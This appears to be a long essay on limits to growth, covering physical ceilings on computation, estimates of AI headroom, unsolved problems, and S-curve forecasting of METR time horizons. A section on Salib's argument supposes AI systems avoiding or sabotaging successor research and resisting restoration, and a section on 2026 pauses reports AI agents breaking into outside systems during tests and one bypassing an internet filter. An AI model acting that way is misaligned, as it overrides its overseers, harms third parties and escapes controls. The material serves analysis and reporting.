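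The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much information a civilisation can ever process. It carries distant galaxies away until no signal can reach them. Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilisation that sends out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light, which turn the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Machines that travel more than halfway to the horizon can never send anything back, and the expansion weakens the beams from nearer ones. In the simplest version of the calculation, only one sixty-fourth of the energy now inside the horizon ever arrives, about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The horizon also has an extremely low temperature, and a computer must use energy to stay any colder. Dividing the energy that arrives by the minimum needed to process a bit at that temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

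Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, cannot continue for more than 600 years. That figure matches 399 doublings of 18 months each, starting from a single bit. Computers are already far past one bit, so less time remains. *The future of growth* reports that Krauss later put the remaining time at under 400 years.

If all research requires computing, the finite-effort test implies that a finite total of computation would also cap knowledge in Jones's model. The cap would be very high. If a lifetime of human thought takes about 10^24 calculations, the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived performed about 10^35, and the future could hold at least 10^80 times as many calculations. Even if ideas get harder to find as quickly as β = 3 implies, knowledge could grow by a factor of more than 10^26.

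All these limits assume that current physics is roughly right. In *The future of growth*, Vinding acknowledges that people have wrongly predicted limits to growth before, usually because innovation overcame shortages of food or raw materials. He considers established physical laws a much safer basis for predicting limits than such shortages, and adds that the estimates of these limits could also be far too high.

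### Estimates for AI

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much further AI can improve. They also discuss the question in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). They measure improvement in effective compute and divide its growth into three sources.

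| Source of growth | Estimated headroom | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10^13 | Comparison with human learning, plus guesses about improving on it |
| Chip technology | About 10^6 | Landauer's bound |
| Chip production | About 10^5 on Earth, 10^14 with all the Sun's energy | Available solar energy |

For software, they estimate that the brain performs 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, and they project that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, would use 10^29 in training. If a calculation is equally useful in both, matching the brain would make training 10^5 times as efficient. They multiply this by a further 10^4 to 10^12 for improvements on the brain, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best algorithms. The total gain in efficiency is 10^9 to 10^17, with 10^13 in the middle.

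The chip estimate rests more directly on physics. If a calculation with 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, Landauer's bound allows 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. That leaves room for chips to become about 3 million times more energy-efficient, and reversible computing might allow more. The production estimate assumes that AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Capturing all of the Sun's output would multiply that by another billion.

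The three estimates multiply to about 10^24 on Earth and 10^33 with the whole Sun. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions, and set aside regulation and other human constraints. The software figure is the weakest. In the LessWrong discussion of a related paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson says he estimated gains beyond the brain by asking various people for guesses and having others review them. He calls the resulting limits "especially speculative" and accepts that his simulations should have used a wider range. The ends of the 10^9 to 10^17 range already differ by a factor of 100 million.

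Even a correct figure for effective compute would not measure intelligence, because the gain from more computing power depends on the problem. With 10^24 times as much computing power, the largest solvable n rises by only about 80 if the problem takes 2^n steps, but becomes 100 million times as large if it takes n³ steps.

### Limits of a method and limits of nature

Ord lists several limits that AI could reach besides physical ones. The last column of the table adds what could lift each limit.

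| Ceiling | What remains limited | What could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | An optimal reasoner still needs experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and cannot predict everything | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The best possible system running on the energy of one star | More resources, which grow at most as t³ |
| Hardware paradigm | The best possible silicon chip | Another kind of hardware |
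| Algorithmic paradigm | The best possible neural network | Another kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Skills that are hard to put into words or depend on context | New data, including from experiments |
| Earlier limits | Whatever the AI that began the process lacked | A better starting point |

Only the first two are limits of nature. The other four are limits of particular methods, and a plateau they cause can end when someone finds a different method. For example, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that today's kind of chip can become about 200 times as energy-efficient. If progress stopped there, Landauer's bound would still allow computing about 15,000 times as efficient, even though it would look as though computing had reached a physical limit. Many technologies follow an S-curve like this before another replaces them.

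This matters for unsolved problems because writers often cite a limit of nature to explain a plateau caused by a limit of method. A quick check is to compare the current level with the supposed limit. If chips are still a factor of 3 million away from Landauer's bound, the bound cannot be slowing them now. Ord also mentions that a system could hit a ceiling without reaching any kind of perfection, if it became so large or complex that managing it absorbed all further gains.

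### How long the headroom lasts

At a constant growth rate g, a headroom of H lasts for

t = ln(H) / g

At 2% a year, each factor of ten therefore lasts about 115 years. The table compares that pace with a tenfold increase every year.

| Quantity | Headroom | Years at 2% | Years at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of today's kind of chip | 200 | 265 | 2.3 |
| Energy from solar power on Earth | 3,000 | 400 | 3.5 |
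| Efficiency of chips up to Landauer's bound | 3 million | 750 | 6.5 |
| AI software | 10^13 | 1,500 | 13 |
| AI effective compute, using the whole Sun | 10^33 | 3,800 | 33 |

If growth stays exponential, even enormous room to grow runs out quickly, because the time it lasts increases only with the logarithm of its size. *The future of growth* quotes a similar calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, who assumes that the world economy doubles every 15 years. After 3,000 years at that pace, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy equal to one person's at today's living standard. Permanent exponential growth in anything that needs matter or energy is therefore practically impossible.

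The same ceilings may be irrelevant to a civilisation whose growth has already slowed. If AI software improved each year by 2% of today's level, it would take 500 trillion years to reach a ceiling 10^13 times higher. A limit can certainly exist and still be too distant to explain anything that happens in the next thousand years. Long before reaching it, a civilisation could get stuck on a solvable problem that none of its minds can solve.

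## Soluble problems that might stay unsolved for good

A soluble problem can still cap growth if nobody is ever able to find the solution, or if everybody stops looking. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives reasons to doubt that either will happen. His *technological completion conjecture* is that humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively stop. A civilisation that had gained them all would be at technological maturity.

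Bostrom compares the set of possible capabilities to a large but finite box, and research to sand that people pour into it. Where they pour determines where the sand piles up first, but enough sand fills the whole box. Research funding likewise affects which capabilities arrive early. The neglected ones arrive later, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and theories have made them achievable with very little effort.

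The analogy works only if the sand can reach every corner and never runs out. Bostrom acknowledges that some corners might stay empty, because a physically possible technology might be too hard to develop even with endless effort, or people might continue research for ever without developing it. Whether the sand runs out depends on what "effectively cease" means. Research could continue for ever but shrink so quickly that it adds up to a finite total, so by the finite-effort test the condition should be that total effort has no limit.

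Researchers can sometimes show that a solution exists long before anyone can build it. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this theoretical applied science, which means working out the properties of a possible machine from established physics or by simulation. Bostrom considers it arguably the best method for such questions, although it does not always produce an undisputed answer.

### A plateau caused by difficulty

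Bostrom describes a possible future in which technology advances well beyond today's level and then stops for good, before it has radically changed human life. The laws of physics would be a poor explanation for such a plateau, because they seem to allow far more advanced technology. If further progress required many hard steps that people could take one at a time, difficulty would be a poor explanation too, because it would slow progress without stopping it.

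Difficulty could cause a permanent plateau only if nobody could divide the task into feasible steps. Bostrom's example is an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers can neither improve by trial and error nor build from separately tested parts.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, and an engineer gets each part right 90% of the time. If she can test the parts one by one and rebuild the faulty ones, she has to make about 1,100 parts. If she can test only the whole machine, and the test shows only whether everything works, she has to get all the parts right at once, which happens about once in 6 × 10^45 attempts.

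Some real technologies may have a milder form of this problem. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety mechanisms often backfire because they make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail. Adding guards to a site, for instance, makes it more likely that one of them works for the other side. Bostrom finds such arguments problematic even for single technologies. A general plateau would also require barriers on every route to radical change, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI.

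### Deutsch's case that problems are soluble

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Bostrom in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people can solve any problem that physics allows them to solve, given the right knowledge. If no law of nature forbade something, but people could not achieve it whatever they knew, their failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Laws of nature describe such regularities, so a law would forbid it after all.

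This argument shows at most that the right knowledge could exist, not that anyone can find it. Suppose a lock has 500 on-off switches and opens at only one setting. The knowledge needed to open it fits into 500 bits, but if there are no clues to the setting and nobody can force the lock, people can only try settings at random. Even if a civilisation used every bit in Krauss and Starkman's limit to try a new setting, its chance of success would be less than 1 in 10^30.

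Deutsch's conclusion still holds for the lock, because no law of nature forbids a lucky guess. But in practice the lock would limit growth. Most scientific problems are much easier to make progress on, because partial solutions give clues and people can often find a way around the obstacle. A problem like the lock would cap a capability only if there were no other way to obtain it.

Deutsch also doesn't predict that people will solve every soluble problem. He thinks most past societies were *static*, meaning that they stayed the same because they suppressed criticism and new ideas. In his view, such a society can fail because it lacks knowledge that its members could have created. He and Bostrom therefore agree on the most important condition here, that people keep trying.

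### Problems beyond one kind of mind

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that humans can never solve some problems. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, and people can grasp some things that monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason to expect human minds to be free of such limits.

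McGinn's main example is the property of the brain that produces consciousness. Through introspection we know our experiences but not the brain processes behind them. Through perception, even with the best instruments, we observe the brain as an object in space but not the experiences. McGinn argues that theories designed to explain what we perceive will only add more spatial properties, so they will never explain how the brain produces consciousness. He considers the link between the two an ordinary natural fact, which another kind of mind might easily understand.

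The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with monkeys because people understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness, whereas a monkey does not even understand questions about electrons. This is a reason to doubt the comparison, but people may understand a question and still be unable to understand its answer.

Even if McGinn is right, the closure he describes applies to one kind of mind. It also concerns understanding, and people can control many things they do not understand. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a theory of how the brain produces the consciousness the drugs take away.

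A civilisation might also produce other kinds of mind without first understanding its own, as evolution did when it turned ape minds into human ones. Bostrom discusses *uploading*, in which engineers would scan a brain in detail and simulate it on a computer. With better scans and more computing power, they would need less neuroscience. An exact copy would have the same blind spots as the original, so the engineers would then have to vary the copies and test which could do more. Cognitive closure caps growth only if it applies to every mind that a civilisation could become or build.

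Deutsch argues that even human minds can in principle grasp any explanation. A universal computer can run any program given enough time and memory, and he thinks people are universal in a similar sense. The step from computing to understanding is doubtful, because someone with enough paper could run a program by hand without understanding it. But that person would still get the program's answers, which may be all that technological growth requires.

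### Rising costs and finished sciences

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher expected science to slow because of its rising cost. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), he argued that researchers explore the easily accessible parts of nature first and then need ever more powerful equipment to reach more extreme temperatures, pressures and energies. He proposed that the number of first-rate discoveries grows only as the logarithm of the total resources spent.

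Suppose scientists spend the same amount every year and make ten first-rate discoveries in the first ten years. Under Rescher's law, the next ten take 90 years, and the ten after those take 900. The law applies to any mind that has to pay for experiments, human or not, but it only delays discoveries. Rescher expected discovery to keep slowing but never stop.

An exception is a problem that people cannot solve by spreading the work over a longer time. The Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres round, collides protons at 13.6 trillion electronvolts. Physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become strong at an energy about 10^15 times as high. With the same magnets, a collider for that energy would have to be roughly 2,500 light-years round, and a thousand years of experiments with smaller machines would not replace one experiment with it. This could be a true limit on direct experiments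 but not necessarily on knowledge, because physicists might find a better kind of accelerator or learn the same thing from traces of the early universe.

Two other writers thought that basic science was running out of questions. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that sciences with a bounded subject, such as geography, eventually finish their work. He thought biology was nearly finished because researchers had solved the central problem of heredity. Physics seemed more open-ended, but he expected it to become too expensive and too hard to understand. The science journalist John Horgan made a similar argument in *The End of Science* (1996). He thought theories such as evolution, quantum mechanics and the big bang were broadly right, so later scientists would mostly fill in details. Those who wanted to do more would turn to what he called "ironic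 science", speculation that nobody can test.

The timing of these claims counts against them. Stent's book appeared a few years before biologists first combined DNA from different species, and Horgan's appeared two years before astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Horgan could answer that neither discovery overturned the basic picture, but that would make his claim almost impossible to test, because it would depend on what counts as basic.

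If science really were finished, every mind would be equally limited, because there would be nothing left to discover. But no unsolved basic problem would be holding growth back, and technology could keep advancing until it had used everything the finished science allowed. Horgan's untestable questions are different because they might have answers that nobody could ever confirm. They would limit what people know about the world, but not necessarily what they can do.

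Stent also argued that prosperity would weaken the ambition that drives progress, so that people would eventually settle for a comfortable life. Progress could then stop even if there was more to discover, leaving many soluble problems unsolved.

### When growth becomes dangerous

The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner thought that danger, rather than comfort, might make civilisations give up progress. His *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975) describes three crises that he expects technological civilisations to face: overpopulation, self-destruction and, after some thousands of years, genetic degeneration, because medicine weakens natural selection. Earlier societies could often escape their problems by emigrating or expanding, but none of these three has an external solution, so a civilisation has to change itself.

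Von Hoerner argues that competition drives development but becomes too dangerous once weapons can destroy everyone. A civilisation then needs a strong world government and a preference for stability. Those that fail may get another chance, or another species on the same planet may, until only very stable civilisations remain. The result is stagnation, the "crisis to end all crises". If the civilisation has also turned to selective breeding, he sees some chance that it will breed a contented species that never wants to change again.

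He presents this as a possibility, hopes it is wrong, and admits that he argues with slogans instead of derivations. He suggests radio contact with other civilisations as a way out, because it would provide competition without the risk of war. He calculates that if one star in ten produces a civilisation that at some point looks for contact, each civilisation must keep trying for at least 2,000 years to have a good chance of an answer. If one star in a thousand does, the minimum rises to 6,000 years. A civilisation would therefore need to be curious enough to start looking and stable enough to continue for millennia.

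A mathematical version of growth running into danger comes from studies of cities. Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues published the model in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007). A city of N people produces resources in proportion to N^β, spends some on upkeep and uses the rest to grow:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E) · N^β − (R/E) · N

Y₀ sets how much the city produces, R is the upkeep per person and E is the resources needed to add a person. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually uses everything the city produces, and the population stops growing. If β is 1, growth is exponential. Bettencourt and colleagues found values above 1 for wages, patents and other products of social contact. Larger cities then produce more per person, and if the initial surplus is large enough, the population in the equation becomes infinite in a finite time.

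Real resources would run out before that date, so the model predicts a crisis. A major innovation can prevent it by changing the constants and starting a new growth curve. But the time until the next crisis shrinks as the city grows, roughly as 1/N^(β−1). With β at 1.15, a city ten times as large has about 71% as much time. Suppose the population grows tenfold between innovations and the first interval lasts 100 years. The next ones last about 71, 50 and 35 years, and the infinite series adds up to about 342 years. If every major innovation takes some minimum time, people eventually cannot innovate fast enough to prevent the next crisis.

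Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett applied this pattern to planets in *Asymptotic Burnout and Homeostatic Awakening* (2022). They suggest that a highly connected global civilisation behaves like one enormous city and collapses when it needs innovations faster than it can produce them. They call this collapse "asymptotic burnout". A civilisation can avoid it by recognising the danger in time and putting stability ahead of growth. Either outcome could explain why astronomers have found no signs of large, expanding civilisations.

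These models assume that a surplus automatically becomes more growth. World population shows how badly that assumption can fail. Von Hoerner found that the population and its growth rate had both risen about fortyfold in 2,000 years. The natural law for such data is

dN/dt = a₀ · N²

With a₀ at 5 × 10^−12 a year and 3.73 billion people in 1972, the population becomes infinite after 54 years, in 2026. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had named the day, Friday 13 November 2026, in a well-known 1960 paper that von Hoerner cites. Yet the UN counted 8.2 billion people in 2025, and growth has fallen below 1% a year. Population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children, without a global collapse. If a fitted equation reaches infinity in a finite time, growth cannot continue in the same way, but it need not end in disaster.

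### Can a halt last for ever?

Even if burnout destroyed a civilisation, the survivors might rebuild it. Bostrom points out that all known collapses were local, and he finds it hard to think of a plausible global collapse that humanity would survive but could never recover from. A civilisation could also collapse and recover repeatedly, but some mechanism would then have to stop every recovery from leading to lasting growth, without ever causing extinction. If each cycle had even a 1% chance of ending in lasting growth or extinction, the chance of the pattern continuing beyond 500 cycles would be below 1%.

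A deliberate halt has to meet demanding conditions too. Bostrom asks how enough people would come to oppose further development, how they could stop every country and underground group, and how the policy could survive for tens of thousands of years. He adds that the means of enforcing a halt might themselves transform human life, as worldwide mind control would.

That last objection matters less for ceilings. Bostrom needs it because his plateau lies below the point where life changes radically. A civilisation that used mind control to prevent all further research would be past that point, but its growth would still be capped. He accepts that a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance could make a plateau last. Von Hoerner's contented species would be a biological version of such a plateau.

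### An AI that declines to build its successor

AI systems might one day decide for themselves whether to stop AI development. The usual expectation is that they would continue. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will", since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

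The legal scholar Peter Salib disagrees. According to Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, a more capable system with different goals would threaten the AI that built it, just as it would threaten people. An AI that cannot ensure its successor shares its goals therefore has a reason not to build one. (Salib writes of what AI systems fear and want, but the argument needs only systems that act as if they had such states.)

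Salib gives two reasons why an AI could fail to pass on its goals by copying its *objective function*, the formula that scored its behaviour during training. One is that the successor could become a rival. If the formula rewards an AI for each paper clip it makes, a successor with its own copy gets credit only for its own paper clips, so it competes with the first AI for the same metal.

The two systems could share a formula that counts paper clips no matter who makes them, but training does not necessarily make a system care about the formula. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal because that earned it rewards. A more capable successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. Both would score well on the formula, yet each would regard the other's work as a waste of metal.

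Salib cites an experiment that produced this kind of error, *goal misgeneralisation*. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key, in a setting with more chests than keys. They then moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests. The AI collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to value collecting keys, which had previously gone together with opening chests.

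An AI would have to find its real goals among billions of parameters to pass them on, and nobody yet knows how. Whether it refrains from improving itself depends on when it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk of doing so, and to ensure that an improved system shares its goals (Salib calls this last ability alignment).

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
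|---|---|
| Recognising the risk comes first | Waits until it has both of the other abilities |
| Alignment comes first | Improves itself as soon as it can, without pausing |
| Self-improvement, then recognising the risk, then alignment | Improves itself for a while, then pauses |
| Self-improvement, then alignment, then recognising the risk | Improves itself without pausing |

Salib expects AI systems to gain abilities in order of difficulty. Recognising the risk requires little more than knowing that one has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Self-improvement also requires advanced research skills. Alignment is probably hardest, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one with exactly the right goals. Most people can understand the risk, a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that,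 if AI systems can influence progress, it will level off for a time at roughly the human level.

### Replies to Salib

The main reply is that an AI can become more capable without building a successor. When Salib posted a shorter version of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, commenters suggested faster processors, more copies, better knowledge of the world and specialised tools. He answered that such changes were less likely to transform an AI's capability, and that even a very large gain in speed could change its priorities. But moderate changes can add up, and a system that used them to improve at alignment research might then be able to make larger changes safely.

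Partial solutions may also be good enough. One commenter proposed that the AI delete its copies after a short time, before their goals can drift far. Another suggested small changes with regular backups. Salib objected that a system whose goals had changed would not want to restore the old version. An unmodified copy could keep the power to restore it, but only while that copy can control its improved counterpart.

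Competition is a harder problem, because it can give an AI a reason to build a successor that may not share its goals. Suppose an AI sees an 80% chance that a rival will replace it if it does nothing, and a 50% chance that a successor it built would share its goals. Building the successor raises the chance that its goals survive from 20% to 50%. Salib thinks AI systems could avoid such races more easily than people can, by showing one another their code or by reasoning that exact copies will make the same choice. There might also be few enough systems at first for them to coordinate. But if 100 systems each had an independent 99% chance of choosing not to build a successor, the chance that all of them would make that choice is only 37%.

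For now, human developers decide whether to train a more capable model, whatever existing models might prefer. Salib considers whether AI systems would sabotage this research by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. Their reluctance would then be an obstacle, although they would have to succeed against every developer.

His argument applies to any mind, human or artificial, that cannot yet pass on its goals, but it implies only a pause until someone solves alignment. It would imply a ceiling only if alignment were impossible, or too hard for any system stuck at the human level to solve.

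### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, human developers stopped some of their own work because of a related problem. They could not ensure that their most capable AI agents would stay within the limits of a task. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause covered pre-deployment reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

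Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July, when it said that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

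OpenAI began a second pause in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces it to an agent in training that got past an internet filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), instead linked the pause to incidents that summer. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. The pause still appears to be in force in early October.

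Reuters also reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

These cases show an unsolved safety problem slowing growth, but the August pauses had little lasting effect on the frontier. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week halt leaves it about 8% lower than it would have been and delays all later progress by two weeks. OpenAI's second pause could last much longer, but it does not bind other companies, and Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

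Competition also discourages any single company from stopping. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A pause would permanently cap growth only if every actor capable of continuing stopped for ever. If ten developers have stopped and each has an independent 1% chance per year of restarting, the chance that none has restarted is 90% after one year but below 1% after 50. As computing gets cheaper, more actors become capable of continuing, which makes a permanent pause less likely.

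A halt can last for ever only if the chance of a restart shrinks quickly enough. If that chance were one in four in the first century, one in nine in the second, one in sixteen in the third and so on, the halt would have an even chance of being permanent. The chance of a restart might shrink like this if enforcement kept improving or if people gradually lost the knowledge and equipment they needed. Under OpenAI's condition for resuming, by contrast, every improvement in its safeguards brings a restart closer.

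## Estimating a ceiling from a growth curve

Most known limits of nature are too distant to explain a plateau, and nobody can show that a solvable problem will stay unsolved. People who want to estimate the ceiling therefore often fit an S-curve to the growth record. This works well late in the curve but very badly early on, when a forecast would be most useful.

### The procedure

1. Choose a model with a ceiling and at least one without, so that there is something to compare. The logistic curve has its inflection at half the ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, has it at about 37%. If absolute growth peaks at level 50, the logistic puts the ceiling at 100 and the Gompertz curve puts it at 136.
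2. Choose the scale on which errors count. Suppose a curve predicts 8 where the true value is 4, and 220 where it is 200. In levels, the second error is five times as large as the first. In logarithms, the first is seven times as large as the second, because it is off by a factor of two and the other by only 10%. Logarithms are the better choice when measurement errors grow in proportion to the thing measured.
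3. Choose the data range before looking at any results, and include the newest measurements. Dropping a few points at either end can move the ceiling a long way.
4. Fit each model by finding the parameters that make the total squared error as small as possible, or the observed data as probable as possible.
5. Report the uncertainty of the ceiling. Fix the ceiling at one value after another, refit the other parameters each time, and keep every ceiling that fits about as well as the best one. If the fit stays good however high the ceiling goes, the interval has no upper end.
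6. Test the result on later data. A quick version is to remove the last few years, refit, and compare the forecast with what happened. If the estimated ceiling rises every time new data come in, the fit is probably following the end of the record and has not found a limit.

American oil is a favourable case. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to all the crude oil the United States has produced by traditional methods. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the estimated ceiling has a 95% margin of error of only ±2.8%. The midpoint falls in June 1976, give or take three months.

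Those margins hold only if the curve is logistic, and they apply only to the traditional method. Shale oil, which the fit leaves out, later raised total American production above its 1970 peak.

### Why early estimates fail

The table shows how far two logistic curves fall short of a pure exponential with the same growth rate, k. Both curves start at 1, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

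| Exponential | Ceiling of 100 | Shortfall | Ceiling of 1,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 4% | 4.98 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 16.8 | 16% | 19.6 | 2% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 91 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 91% | 500 | 50% |

The shortfall is roughly the fraction of the ceiling that growth has reached. A 10% error can therefore hide a ceiling until growth is about a tenth of the way there, and a factor-of-two error can hide it until about halfway.

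This is even harder in practice because the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. An exponential that starts 2.5% higher and grows 5.5% more slowly stays within 4% of the first curve until that curve reaches about 17. Someone with slightly noisy data would see a good exponential fit and no sign of a ceiling.

The next table shows how a 10% error in a single measurement changes the estimated ceiling when the true ceiling is 100. The calculation uses the generous assumption that the forecaster knows the starting level and k exactly.

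| True level | Estimated ceiling if the reading is 10% too low | If it is 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 26 | No ceiling |
| 16.8 | 59 | 232 |
| 50 | 82 | 122 |
| 91 | 89 | 111 |

A reading that is too low can only lower the estimated ceiling towards the present level, but one that is too high can leave the estimate with no ceiling at all.

Statisticians get the same result with artificial data. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), measurements from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve leave an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling, but they determine the growth rate and starting level more precisely than the same number of measurements spread over the whole curve. A forecaster can therefore know the growth rate accurately and still have almost no idea where growth will stop. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021)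 finds that S-curves often fit past data very well but tend to predict badly unless the data span the inflection point.

### One S-curve after another

Even a well-estimated ceiling may apply to only one technology. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses the airspeed record as an example. He describes three or four generations of aircraft technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. Progress stopped with ramjets at about 3,500 km/h. By his account, nobody had enough economic or political reason to pay for a successor.

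A chain of S-curves can look like steady exponential growth. Suppose each generation of a technology allows ten times the performance of the last, and a new one arrives every 20 years. Performance then grows by about 12% a year on average, although it slows towards the end of every generation. An engineer who fitted a logistic curve to data from the propeller era could have estimated the limit of propellers quite well but badly underestimated the limit of aircraft.

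Such a chain continues only as long as somebody invents the next technology and pays for it, and the curve contains no information about either. The record also depends on which aircraft qualify. The rocket-powered X-15 reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967, but it was dropped from a bomber instead of taking off by itself.

### Two forecasts of saturation

The historian Derek de Solla Price forecast in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that the growth of science as a whole would level off. Science had doubled in size about every 15 years for three centuries, but Price pointed out that it could not grow another hundredfold, because scientists would then outnumber people. He concluded that its growth must be logistic and had probably passed the midpoint in the 1940s or 1950s.

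On a logistic curve, that would have left room for only one more doubling. But scientists kept publishing more. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues estimated in 2021 that publications had grown by about 4% a year over the history of modern science. At that rate, yearly output rises elevenfold in 60 years.

Price was right that such growth had to end. But a hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, or about a century of growth at the old rate, so his limit was too far away to show that the midpoint had already passed.

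Official projections for solar power repeatedly made a similar mistake. Alexander reproduces a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares actual installations with the forecasts in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. Edition after edition showed new installations levelling off at about the latest figure, but they kept growing. If installations grow by 30% a year, a forecast that holds them flat is too low by a factor of 14 after ten years.

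The agency's main scenarios trace the effects of existing and announced policies, and it does not call them forecasts. But anyone who used them to estimate a ceiling would have put it just above the current level every year. According to Alexander, UN projections for countries with falling birth rates have had the same fault, repeatedly showing the decline slowing before it did.

### METR's time horizons

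In 2026 the same dispute arose over AI's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures it by giving each model a set of mostly software tasks and estimating how its success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives the following values.

| Model | Released | Time horizon in minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
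| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizons grow roughly exponentially. The doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so growth appears to have sped up. Part of this speed-up comes from the choice of tasks, because with METR's previous set of tasks the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

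The measure is weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had successfully timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. One of the main researchers behind the measure warned in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026) that many readers overstate its precision.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly increases between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains on METR's chart. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and early 2025 was within this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the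 horizons themselves grew exponentially.

### The case for a bend

METR considers a logistic curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign of slowing. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The inflection point of the fitted curve was 6 June 2025. They do not state a ceiling, but horizons around that date were close to 100 minutes. Since a sigmoid's inflection point lies at half its ceiling, their curve must flatten near 200 minutes.

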